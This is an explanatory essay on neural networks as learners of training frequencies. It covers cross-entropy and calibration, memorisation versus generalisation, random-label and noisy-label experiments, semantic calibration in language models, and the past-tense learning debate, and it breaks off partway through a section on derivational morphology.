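# Neural networks as learners of training frequencies, and what this means for generalisation and understanding

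## How a network learns from examples, and three things it may learn

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the opening words of a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. The function contains adjustable numbers called weights. A network in a textbook exercise may have a dozen, while a large language model has many billions. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by changing them little by little until the outputs match a collection of examples. Such networks now recognise and generate images, and write text and computer programs.

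A network usually outputs a probability for each possible answer, and the usual measure of error is lowest when those probabilities equal the frequencies of the answers in the data. Some critics infer that a network holds only statistics of its training examples. Infinite Faculty's essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* cites two of their metaphors, the "stochastic parrot" and the "blurry JPEG" of the web. To judge the critics' inference, one needs to know what training rewards and how networks handle inputs unlike their examples.

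### One step of training

The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression*, from Dive into Deep Learning, describes close to the smallest useful example, a network that sorts four-pixel greyscale pictures into cats, chickens and dogs. For each class, the network multiplies each pixel value by a weight, then adds the products and a constant to get a score. Suppose the scores for one picture are 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. Scores can be negative and need not add up to one, so the network raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. This operation, called the softmax, gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10.

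Cross-entropy loss measures how badly these probabilities fit the correct labels. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, averaged over the examples. If the picture shows a chicken, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If it shows a dog, the loss is −ln 0.10, or 2.30 nats. The loss is near zero when the network is confident and right, but it can grow without limit as the network becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

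Gradient descent works out, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, then moves all the weights a short way in the direction that reduces the loss. With softmax and cross-entropy, the slope of the loss for each score is the predicted probability minus the observed outcome, which is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. For the chicken picture, the slopes are 0.21, −0.31 and 0.10. Subtracting them from the scores gives new scores of 0.79, 2.51 and 0.20. The probability of "chicken" rises from 0.69 to 0.78, and the loss falls from 0.37 to 0.25.

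Real training adjusts the weights, which in turn changes the scores. Each weight changes by the slope for its class, times the pixel value it multiplies, times a small constant that the engineer chooses. A deep network has many layers of sums and simple non-linear functions between the input and the scores, so training uses the chain rule of calculus to calculate the slopes backwards through all of them. Otherwise the step is the same, and training repeats it many times over small batches of examples.

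### Why the loss is lowest at the frequencies

Each of these pictures has one right label, but a sentence can continue in several ways. Suppose a training text contains 100 sentences that begin "The cat slept on the", of which 60 continue with "mat", 30 with "sofa" and 10 with "roof". The network receives the same words each time, so it gives the same three probabilities. Its average loss over the 100 sentences depends on those probabilities as follows.

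| Prediction | mat | sofa | roof | Average loss (nats) | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the frequencies | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.898 | 0 |
| Uniform | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.099 | 0.201 |
| Overconfident | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.262 | 0.364 |

The overconfident prediction has a higher loss than the uniform one, even though it ranks the most frequent word first. If the network had to output a single word, the matching and overconfident predictions would both give "mat" and be right 60 times in 100. Their losses differ because each of the 40 other sentences has a loss of −ln 0.05, or 3.00 nats, under the overconfident prediction.

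No other choice of probabilities beats the matching one. Write *p* for the frequencies in the data and *q* for the network's probabilities. Then

−Σ *p* ln *q* = −Σ *p* ln *p* + Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*).

The left side is the cross-entropy. The first term on the right is the entropy of the data, which does not contain *q*, so training cannot change it. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the data. It is never negative, because its negative, Σ *p* ln(*q*/*p*), is at most Σ *q* − Σ *p*, which is zero, since ln *x* is at most *x* − 1. The divergence is zero only when *q* equals *p* for every outcome. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) uses the same identity for language models, with *p* as the distribution of whole texts. Even a perfect language model therefore has a loss above zero, equal to the entropy of the text.

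The slopes match the algebra. The average of "predicted minus observed" over the 100 sentences is *q* − *p*. A network that starts from the uniform prediction has a slope of −0.27 for "mat", so training raises that score, by less and less as the probability nears 0.60. Training here moves the predictions toward each word's conditional frequency, which is how often the word occurs among the cases that share a context.

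Those 100 sentences shared one context, but most inputs seldom repeat. Hardly any photograph occurs twice in a training set, and a run of twenty words seldom recurs. This is also a problem for n-gram prediction, the older method of counting which word follows the last few. If an image occurs once, with the label "shirt", then the conditional frequency of "shirt" for that image is 100% in the training set. The frequencies in this finite set are called the empirical distribution. Any network that gives each training image its recorded label with full confidence has zero loss on this distribution, whatever it predicts for other images.

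The training distribution, the source from which the examples came, can have quite different frequencies from the examples themselves. Dive into Deep Learning gives the case of a blurry photograph of a garment, where 60% of the garments that look like this are shirts and 40% are T-shirts. The expected loss over the source for such photographs is lowest when the network gives shirt a probability of 0.6 and T-shirt 0.4. Engineers want a low loss on the source, but during training they can only measure the loss on the sample.

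### Calibration

A network is calibrated if the probabilities it outputs match observed frequencies. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an image classifier, whose predictions at 80% confidence should be correct 80% of the time. Calibration is a weaker requirement than accuracy. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but the forecasts are of little use because they are the same every day.

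Training on cross-entropy does not guarantee calibration when the network can compute only some functions, even though the true probabilities minimise the loss. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a counterexample in which one class is spread evenly from −3 to 1 on a line and an equally common class is spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability is one half everywhere in the overlap, but logistic regression (the two-class version of the small network above) can only fit a smoothly rising curve, so its probabilities are wrong even at its lowest possible loss.

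Błasiok and colleagues prove that calibration requires that no adjustment of the network's outputs would lower the loss on the source. If answers given with 70% confidence are right 60% of the time, replacing 0.7 with 0.6 lowers that loss, so a network flexible enough to learn the correction should have learned it. They suggest that an earlier generation of image classifiers was badly calibrated because those networks fitted small training sets perfectly, and at that point lowering the training loss no longer lowered the loss on new images.

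The evidence from language models fits this account. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion weights on four sets of questions. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models trained further to follow instructions were not reliably well calibrated, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) likewise treats calibration as a natural result of training with cross-entropy, and says that later reinforcement learning (training on the model's own scored attempts) can weaken it. Calibration is also relative to a distribution, so probabilities that match the frequencies of one source may be badly wrong for another.

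### Examples, frequencies and rules

A network with a low training loss may have learned the training examples themselves, the frequencies of the source they came from, or the rule that produced them. An invented example shows how these can differ. A source issues two-digit numbers, each labelled "yes" if it is divisible by three and "no" if it isn't. It happens to issue only nine numbers: 12, 42 and 72, labelled "yes", and 25, 35, 55, 65, 85 and 95, labelled "no". Four of these form the training set. The table gives the probability of "yes" under three functions that a network might compute.

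| Input | Stored examples | Frequencies by last digit | Divisibility rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (training, yes) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 42 (training, yes) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 (training, no) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 35 (training, no) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 65 (new, from the source) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 (new, never issued) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The function that stores examples returns the four recorded answers and, for any other number, the overall share of "yes", two in four. The frequency function has learned that numbers ending in 2 always go with "yes" and numbers ending in 5 with "no", which is exactly true of this source. All three functions have a training loss of zero. Testing them on 65 separates the storing function from the other two, but only a test on a number like 45 can separate the frequency function from the one that learned the rule. The source never issues such numbers, so the functions' answers to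 them affect neither the training loss nor the loss on fresh samples. If the source had issued all two-digit numbers, the last digit would have been a poor guide and the frequency function would have failed during training.

In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) produced the same situation with a real network. They trained a transformer, the design behind most language models, on strings of *a*s followed by an equal number of *b*s. These strings obey two rules: the numbers of *a*s and *b*s are equal, and no *a* follows a *b*. They then gave the network prompts such as "abaa", which break the ordering rule and have probability zero in training, so the loss does not depend on how the network completes them. In 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 training runs, the network still made the numbers equal. Two other networks received additional training that pushed them towards or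 away from such completions. Both reached the same minimal test loss, but they followed the equal-number rule at very different rates.

One also cannot always tell from a correct answer how the network reached it. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that prints the 31 digits of 2 to the power 100, which it may have stored or calculated. They define memorisation as the information a model holds about its particular dataset beyond what it holds about the process that generated the data. To measure how much models can memorise, they trained them on random strings, which contain no general patterns to learn, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. On real text, models memorised specifics until they reached that capacity. As the datasets grew further, the models memorised less and learned reusable patterns instead.

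A single network can do several of these things at once. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) analyses training data in which some labels follow a rule and others are arbitrary facts, with nothing to mark which is which. A large enough model can devote part of its capacity to the rule and part to the facts. It is therefore often better to ask what a network does on a given input than whether it memorises or generalises overall.

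### Inductive bias

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour one of the many functions that fit the same examples. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) distinguish a restriction, which makes some functions impossible for the learner to learn, from a preference among the functions it can learn. Every learner must have some inductive bias, but according to the no-free-lunch theorems, no bias is good for all problems.

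Part of a neural network's bias towards simple functions comes from its design. Valle Pérez and collaborators, as reported in Infinite Faculty, found that randomly chosen weights produce a simple function exponentially more often than a complex one. Gradient descent adds to this bias. When many examples share a pattern, their updates move the weights in the same direction and add up, whereas the update from an arbitrary exception is not reinforced by others. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) describes a direct test in which each training output had a long part generated by a common rule and a short random ending that the network could only memorise. With larger training sets, the network fitted the long part first.

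Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the common explanation that all this is simply a preference for simplicity. They argue that the simplicity of a single function depends on the language that describes it, and they know of no theorem linking it to success on new inputs. The number example illustrates the dependence on language. In decimal notation, the last-digit function looks simpler than divisibility by three. In base three, however, a number is divisible by three exactly when its last digit is 0: 12, 42 and 45 become 110, 1120 and 1200, while 25 and 35 become 221 and 1022. A bias towards simple functions helps only if the data are simple in the language that the network in effect uses, which is an assumption about the world or about how people collect data.

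### The random-label experiment

One experiment forced this question on the field. Textbooks had explained generalisation by limited capacity, on the grounds that a learner that can produce only a small range of functions cannot fit noise, so if it fits the training data, it has probably found a real pattern. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016, presented in 2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested whether successful image networks were limited in this way. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one.

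A network with 1.6 million weights, trained on the true labels without added safeguards against overfitting, reached 100% accuracy on the training images and about 86% on new ones. With random labels, it again reached 100% on the training images but 9.8% on new ones, where guessing gives 10%. The researchers changed only the labels, and training took just a little longer. On the larger ImageNet collection, a network fitted 95% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories. Networks also fitted images made of random pixels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can fit any labelling of *n* examples with *d* input values each. For 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, this is about 103,000 weights, far fewer than the 1.6 million in the first network.

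Gradient descent can fit a network to random labels, so, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, the capacity explanation cannot be rescued by claiming that training never reaches the wild functions a network could express. The classical theorems remain true, but they do not explain why networks that can fit any labels generalise. If the same network, trained in the same way, generalises from true labels but not from random ones, the difference must lie in how its inductive bias matches the structure of the data.

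In a follow-up from October 2026, *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth examined how memorising networks label images outside their training set. They trained 20 networks from different starting weights on the same random labels. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On new images, they grew increasingly confident during training but disagreed with one another, so the label a new image received depended on the network's starting weights. Twenty networks trained on the true labels mostly agreed on new images as well. Attri and Guth cautiously conclude that networks seem to exploit no inductive bias when they memorise arbitrary labels. Their evidence comes from one modest type of network on one dataset.

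They also found that a network's storage is not quite like a table of separate entries. The more random labels a network had to learn, the fewer times it needed to see each one, down to a limit of about 35 presentations. They can't explain this yet.

### Three tests of generalisation

Asking whether a network generalises can mean three things, which the number example illustrates. The first is whether it does well on new inputs from the same distribution, such as 65. The second is whether it does well when the set of possible inputs, which statisticians call the support, stays the same but their frequencies change, for instance when most questions are about 95. The third is whether it does well on inputs outside the support, such as 45. Researchers call both the second and third tests out-of-distribution, but they require different things of a network. A network that had the right conditional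 frequencies for every possible input would still predict as well as possible if only the mix of inputs changed. Real networks do worse, because training weights each input by how often it occurs, and errors on rare inputs add little to the average error until those inputs become common.

In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) measured both effects in program synthesis, the task of writing a program from examples of what it should do. They listed about seven million arithmetic programs built from a variable *x*, the four basic operations and functions such as sine and square root, with at most six operators each. A transformer received 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs and had to write a program that reproduced them all. Because the researchers had made every program, they could measure how far each test program lay from the training set, both in structure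 (the arrangement of the code) and in behaviour (the shape of the curve it computes).

To change only the frequencies, they drew training sets of a million programs in different ways. A model trained on programs spread evenly over behaviours solved 30.5% of new programs of the same kind at the first attempt, but only about 10% of those from the other distributions. A model trained on programs diverse in both structure and behaviour solved about 19% on every test. The fairest comparison is on the test set spread evenly over structures, because neither model had trained for it. There the first model solved 10.6% and the diverse model 19.5%. On the behaviour test, however, the diverse model solved only 18.9%, compared with the first model's 30.5%.

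To test models outside the region covered by the training data, Voigt and colleagues trained them on the 80% of programs nearest the centre of the collection and held out the outer 20%. When they measured distance by behaviour, success stayed at 13.1%. When they measured it by structure, success fell from 18.8% on new programs inside that region to 13.0% outside it, and larger models did not close the gap. In the tests with changed frequencies, the unfamiliar programs that models solved also tended to be closer to training programs than the ones they failed to solve. Voigt and colleagues conclude that the models work by "fuzzy behavioral retrieval" and do not compose solutions from first principles.

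That seems too strong for the behaviour test. No training program computed the tested curves, so the models could not have solved even the 13.1% by looking up a program. The drop on new structures is better evidence of a limit. However, programs far from the centre may also be inherently harder, and the study did not train a model on the outer region to find out. The models were also small, with at most eight layers, and had to write each program without intermediate reasoning.

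## Image classifiers that repeat the error rate in their training labels

The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels did no better than guessing on new images. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, tried a milder corruption that mislabelled only cats. They also used CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include cats, dogs, ships and trucks, but they labelled each of the 50,000 training images either "animal" or "object". They then changed each cat's label to "object" with a probability of 30%. Cats make up a tenth of the images, so about 1,500 images, or 3% of the total, ended up with the wrong label. Finally, they trained a WideResNet, a standard image network, until it reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones.

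The network called roughly 30% of new cats objects, and its answers for other animals hardly suffered. Nakkiran and Bansal report much the same result for essentially every good network design that they trained to zero error. With so little noise, the networks could instead have made a few errors on every kind of new image, or on all animals alike, since no label separated cats from dogs.

### Samples instead of best guesses

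The network made this error only on cats, so it must have separated cats from other animals internally, although neither the labels nor the task required it to. The error rate is also odd, because 70% of cats in the noisy source are labelled "animal", which makes "animal" the best single answer for every cat. A classifier that always gives the most probable label, which statisticians call Bayes-optimal, would call no cats objects and would disagree with the noisy labels on 30% of cats. The trained network behaved more like a sampler that labels each cat "object" with a probability of 0.3. Such a sampler disagrees with a fresh noisy label whenever exactly one of the two is "object", which happens for 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of cats.

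In another experiment, Nakkiran and Bansal kept all ten CIFAR-10 labels but changed one class's label to another's with a probability that they varied from 0 to 1. A Bayes-optimal classifier would never give images of the first class the second label while this probability was below one half, and would always do so above it. Instead, the share of new images that the network mislabelled in this way rose almost in step with the share mislabelled in the training data.

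The fact that cross-entropy is lowest at the true frequencies does not explain this, because each photograph occurs only once in the training set and the network has fitted its recorded label. The 30% is a frequency among the network's final decisions across many cats, not a probability it gives for any one cat. Nakkiran and Bansal also found the pattern in decision trees and support vector machines, which are not trained with cross-entropy or any other loss that is lowest at the true frequencies.

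### Distributional generalisation and feature calibration

Generalisation usually means that a classifier's average error is about the same on training examples and on new ones. Nakkiran and Bansal extend this to many other averages. Let *f* be the trained classifier, and let *T*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) be any function that takes an input and the classifier's answer and returns a number between 0 and 1. The classifier has distributional generalisation with respect to a family of such functions if, for every *T* in the family,

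average of *T*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) over training inputs ≈ average of *T*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) over new inputs.

If *T* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this is ordinary generalisation. If *T* is 1 when the picture shows a cat and the answer is "object", both averages in the cat experiment are about 0.03. The family cannot contain every function, because some functions pick out individual training images.

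Classifiers that reproduce all their training labels, called interpolating classifiers, also reproduce the errors in those labels. If their answers to new inputs have the same distribution as their answers to the training inputs, they repeat the label source's errors on new inputs at the same rate.

The feature calibration conjecture specifies a family of functions for which this should hold. A feature *L* sorts inputs into groups, such as the ten CIFAR-10 classes. It is distinguishable, with error *ε*, if a network of the same kind, trained in the same way on the same number of examples but with the groups as labels, sorts a new input correctly with a probability of at least 1 − *ε*. The conjecture is that, for every such feature,

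(*L*(*x*), *f*(*x*)) ≈ (*L*(*x*), *y*),

where *y* is the source's label and the two joint distributions differ by at most *ε* in the probability of any event. In other words, within any group that the network could have learned to recognise, its answers occur about as often as the labels do. Nobody has to tell it what the groups are.

Which features matter therefore depends on the learner. A simpler network, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, misclassifies about 37% of CIFAR-10 images even when trained on correct labels. It cannot reliably tell cats from dogs, and it did not reproduce the cat result.

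The effect also occurs without label noise. Of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, 116 are breeds or varieties of dog, and networks often confuse one kind of dog with another. Terriers make up 22.4% of the dogs in ImageNet. Nakkiran and Bansal checked how often several publicly available networks classified a dog as a terrier.

| Network | Accuracy over all categories | Accuracy at telling dogs from the rest | Dogs classified as terriers |
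|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet8 | 46.4% | 97.2% | 19.2% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 98.4% | 20.9% |
| ResNet18 | 69.8% | 99.3% | 22.2% |
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 99.6% | 22.9% |

AlexNet gets nearly half of all images wrong, yet the share of terriers in its predictions is only 1.5 percentage points too low. The match is worst for BagNet8, the network that is worst at recognising dogs, as one would expect from the conjecture.

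The formal bound is looser than the cat result suggests. The WideResNet misclassifies about 4% of images when it trains on the ten original classes, so the conjecture allows a discrepancy of 0.04 for that feature. A classifier that called every cat an animal would differ from the noisy source by only 0.03, so it would also satisfy the bound. Heavier noise makes a stricter test. In one run, the researchers kept each image's class with a probability of 50% and switched it to one of two other classes with probabilities of 20% and 30%. Always giving the most probable label would produce a discrepancy of 0.5, but the network reproduced the pattern of confusions on new images.

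### What nearest neighbours suggest about the mechanism

Nakkiran and Bansal proved the conjecture for one simple method, the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new input the label of the closest training example. Write *x* for the new input, *x*′ for its nearest neighbour and *y*′ for that neighbour's label. The proof has two steps:

(*L*(*x*), *y*′) ≈ (*L*(*x*′), *y*′) ≈ (*L*(*x*), *y*).

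For this classifier, a feature is distinguishable if an input *x* and its nearest neighbour *x*′ nearly always belong to the same group. The first step can therefore replace the group of *x* with the group of *x*′, which adds a discrepancy of at most *ε*. The second step assumes that the nearest neighbours of random new inputs are distributed almost like random inputs, with a discrepancy of at most *δ*. This excludes cases where a few unusual training examples are the neighbours of nearly everything. Under that assumption, *x*′ and its label are almost a random labelled example from the source, and the total discrepancy is at most *ε* + *δ*. In the cat experiment, the nearest neighbour of a new cat would usually be another cat, and 30% of the training cats have the label "object".

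The theorem holds for any measure of distance, so it may be relevant to deep networks. Two photographs of cats may differ in almost every pixel and still produce similar activity inside a trained network. If the network's decision on a new cat depends on a few training cats that produce similar activity, it will repeat the errors in their labels at about the rate they occur. Nakkiran and Bansal offer this as an intuition and have not shown that networks work this way. If they are right, a wrong label that the network has memorised also changes its answers for similar images, which would not happen with a look-up table.

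Voting reduces the effect. Suppose a classifier takes the majority label of a new cat's eleven nearest neighbours, all of them cats, each independently mislabelled "object" with a probability of 30%. The classifier then answers "object" only about 8% of the time, because that requires at least six wrong labels. As more neighbours vote, the majority answer converges on the most probable label. Nakkiran and Bansal found that voting also brought groups of networks and of decision trees much closer to the Bayes-optimal classifier.

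This fits a stronger version of the sampling idea, in which training a new classifier amounts to drawing a fresh label for each image. In a test on handwritten digits, 40% of the zeros were relabelled "one", and 100 kernel classifiers (an older method that compares inputs by a fixed formula) were trained on different random samples. For a typical test image, the share of classifiers giving each label was close to that label's probability in the source, with an average discrepancy of 0.036. With some kinds of classifier, different random starting points had the same effect as different training samples. Attri and Guth's networks, whose labels for new images depended on their starting weights, behaved similarly.

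### Stopping before the noise is fitted

The sampling behaviour depends on training the network until it has fitted the wrong labels. A WideResNet that stops training earlier does not label 30% of cats as objects, either in the training set or among new images. Nakkiran and Bansal followed one network through training on noisy CIFAR-10 labels and found that the noise appeared in its predictions for training images and new images at about the same pace. In kernel classifiers trained on handwritten digits, stronger regularisation, a penalty that discourages fitting individual examples, kept the noise out of the predictions for both training and test images and brought the classifier closer to Bayes-optimal.

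These results led Nakkiran and Bansal to a looser conjecture that also covers classifiers that do not interpolate. Within many groups of inputs, a classifier's answers to new inputs should have the same frequencies as its answers to training inputs, whether or not its training answers match the labels. Nakkiran and Bansal could not specify which groups. For a network whose training was stopped early, for instance, it is unclear whether the groups should be those the network can already distinguish or those it could distinguish if fully trained.

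More training data does not necessarily remove the errors caused by wrong labels when a network fits every label. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) trained a WideResNet to sort CIFAR-10 images into animals and vehicles, varying the share of wrong labels and the size of the training set. More noise led to more errors on new images, and as the training set grew, the error levelled off above zero. They call this tempered overfitting, since the noise does lasting but limited harm. Networks that stopped training early were instead "benign", because their error approached the lowest possible value as the data grew. In one comparison on handwritten digits, the same design was benign after a single pass through the data and tempered after training to zero training error.

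### Later proofs and tests

In 2020, proving any version of distributional generalisation for models beyond nearest neighbours was an open problem. Later theorems cover parts of it. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) studies deep networks whose weights can only be 0 or 1. It considers either a network drawn at random from all those that fit the training labels or the smallest network that fits them, rather than one trained by gradient descent. If each label is wrong independently with probability *e*, then with enough data both kinds of network have an error close to 2*e*(1 − *e*) against fresh noisy labels. At *e* = 0.3 this is 42%, the same as the sampler's rate, compared with 30% for a Bayes-optimal classifier.

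This exact result does not cover the cat experiment, because the noise there depends on what the picture shows. For such noise, Harel and colleagues prove only a looser upper limit on the total error, which does not show where the errors fall. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extended the random-draw approach to networks with continuous weights and allowed an adversary to choose which labels to corrupt. Its upper limit on the error grows in proportion to the share of corrupted labels, but a network whose predictions on new inputs were unaffected by the noise would also satisfy it.

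A training method is differentially private if changing one example hardly alters the probabilities of the networks it may produce. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) proves that differential privacy implies distributional generalisation. The theorem supports the general definition but has little bearing on the cat network, since a network that reproduces every arbitrary label must depend heavily on single examples.

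One result limits how widely feature calibration can hold. For simple two-layer networks, *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proves that overfitting is tempered when the input is a single number, and finds that it gradually becomes benign as the number of input dimensions increases. When overfitting is benign, a network can fit each wrong label in a region so small that new inputs almost never fall inside it. This shows that interpolation alone is not enough to produce a sampler, though it is not a strict counterexample to Nakkiran and Bansal's conjecture, which they restricted to "natural" distributions without defining the term.

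They also conjectured that two networks trained on separate samples agree with each other on new images about as often as each is right. This would let engineers estimate accuracy without labels. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) proves that the two rates match if the combined predictions of many such networks are calibrated. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) shows that this calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when an engineer would most want the estimate. Checking the calibration on a new dataset also requires the labels that the method was meant to avoid.

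### Calibration over meanings in language models

A language model outputs probabilities for the next word or piece of a word, but one answer can take many forms, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". In 2025, Nakkiran and colleagues asked whether the probabilities are still calibrated when all the forms of an answer count as one. They sampled 50 responses to each question from the model, then used simple rules or a second language model to reduce each response to a short answer. For factual questions, the second model also grouped answers that meant the same. The share of responses in the largest group is the model's semantic confidence. The model is semantically calibrated if the largest group's answer is correct for 70% of the questions where this share is 70%, and likewise for other shares.

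Training never directly rewards semantic calibration. The explanation starts from a result by Błasiok and colleagues that a miscalibrated network could lower its loss with a simple adjustment. If a model is 70% confident but right only 60% of the time, as in the earlier example, multiplying the probability of every response with its most likely meaning by 6/7, and that of every other response by 4/3, would lower the average loss by 0.6 ln(6/7) + 0.4 ln(4/3), or about 0.023 nats per question, however the answers are worded. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model has perfect semantic calibration exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. They then assume that a well-trained base model already includes any such improvement that is easy to learn.

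The adjustment is harder for a language model than for an image classifier, because a language model produces its response one piece at a time. To make "Paris" answers less likely overall, it has to change the probability of the first word, which might be "Paris", "It's" or "The". It can do this correctly only if it can estimate how its response will probably end. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predicted that a model would be calibrated when it can estimate its own distribution of answers from the question alone, whether or not those answers are right.

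They checked this in more than 650 evaluations, using four sets of questions that covered school mathematics, mostly competition-level mathematics, trivia, and factual questions chosen for their difficulty. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, including on the mathematics. Even base models with under a billion weights were well calibrated, and larger ones were more accurate but no better calibrated.

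On the mathematics problems, confidence no longer matched accuracy when the models reasoned step by step. Before working through a problem, a model usually cannot predict which answer it will reach, so the easy adjustment is not available. Base models that reasoned in steps were underconfident. On the school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up a much smaller share of the 50 responses. To test the explanation, the researchers added a small set of extra weights to five models and trained these weights to predict each model's final answers from the question alone. The settings where this worked poorly, mainly those with step-by-step reasoning, also had the largest calibration errors.

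Models trained further to follow instructions were typically overconfident when they were miscalibrated. Three versions of one seven-billion-weight model help to show why. The original and a version trained on example responses with cross-entropy were fairly well calibrated. A third version, trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, was badly miscalibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues group this method with reinforcement learning. It rewards the preferred response and no longer penalises a mismatch with the frequencies. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models and also found that, on average, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% but raised a standard measure of calibration error by 13.1%. The formatting that chat programs wrap around a question added another 2.7% to the error.

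The language-model result resembles feature calibration, in that both kinds of model match the source on whatever they can easily learn to distinguish. Nakkiran and colleagues note the resemblance but call the exact relation unclear. The two explanations differ. The image classifier copies noise because it has fitted every training label, which raises its loss on new images. The argument for semantic calibration depends on the language model having low loss on new text, and developers usually stop training before that loss starts to rise.

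### Inputs from elsewhere

All of these results concern inputs from the training distribution or close to it. A change in the mix of familiar inputs need not much change the error rate on each kind of input. If half of all new images were cats of the same sort as before, feature calibration would still imply that about 30% of them get the label "object", and the errors from this cause would rise from 3% of all images to 15%. The conjecture gives no prediction for a cartoon of a cat, since it covers only images that the source could produce. Nakkiran and Bansal also caution that agreement between two networks is a worse guide to accuracy on inputs from outside the training distribution.

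The theory of semantic calibration strictly requires the model to have trained on the same distribution as the test questions. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that the training text is large and varied enough for base models to behave as if they meet this requirement, but they would not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) also points out that the 2025 study covered only short answers, which left open whether calibration extends to long scientific answers in which each step depends on earlier ones.

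## Verbs and birthdays as tests of rule learning and memorisation

The wrong labels in the cat experiment were mistakes, so a network gained nothing by learning them, but many exceptions in real data are correct. Most English verbs form the past tense with *-ed*, but *go* becomes *went* and *take* becomes *took*. Fewer than 200 verbs are irregular, yet the most common verbs, such as *be*, *have* and *say*, all are. A speaker therefore has to learn the pattern to handle new verbs and memorise the exceptions. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them or guess.

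### The past-tense debate

Many children first say *went*, then *goed*, and later *went* again. Linguists took *goed* as a sign that the child had learned a rule. Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, built a network that went through similar stages without being given a rule. A single layer of weights connected its input, the sound of a verb, to its output, the sound of the past tense. Both were coded as 460 features, each describing three neighbouring sounds.

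They trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. After ten passes they added 410 less common verbs, most of them regular, and trained it for another 190 passes. The network learned the first ten verbs almost perfectly, began adding *-ed* to irregular verbs once the larger set was included, and then slowly went back to the correct forms. When they tested it on 86 new verbs, it produced the right form for about two thirds of the regular ones.

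Pinker and Prince (1988), in *On Language and Connectionism*, traced the network's childlike errors to the order of training. The share of regular verbs jumped from a fifth to about four fifths when the second batch was added, and they found no such jump in children's vocabularies. Some of the network's answers for new verbs were unlike anything a child says, such as *membled* for *mail* and *squakt* for *squat*. Because it received only sounds, it could not give *ring* and *wring* different past tenses. Its code made reversing a word's sounds as easy to learn as adding an ending, though no known language forms a tense by reversal. Pinker later defended a theory with two mechanisms, a rule that adds *-ed* to any verb and a memory for irregular forms that overrides the rule.

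Later networks removed several of these faults. Plunkett and Marchman (1993), in *From Rote Learning to System Building*, enlarged the vocabulary gradually, and their network still over-regularised some verbs. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, used a type of network then common in machine translation. It learned nearly all its training verbs, including the irregular ones, and got about 99% of unseen regular verbs right. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are We There Yet?*, retrained that network from different starting weights and compared its past tenses for invented verbs with people's. Agreement varied from run to run, and even the pooled results matched people's less well than those of an older program that derives explicit rules from a list of verbs.

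### Rules or analogy in a language model

High accuracy on regular verbs does not show how a network gets them right. It could produce *walked* by applying a rule that adds *-ed*, or by comparing *walk* with stored pairs such as *talk* and *talked*. In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) therefore chose a pattern that varies more, the use of *-ity* or *-ness* to turn English adjectives into nouns. Adjectives ending in *-ish* take *-ness*, as in *selfishness*, and those ending in *-able* mostly take *-ity*. Among adjectives ending in *-ive* or *-ous*, some take *-ity* and others take *-ness*.

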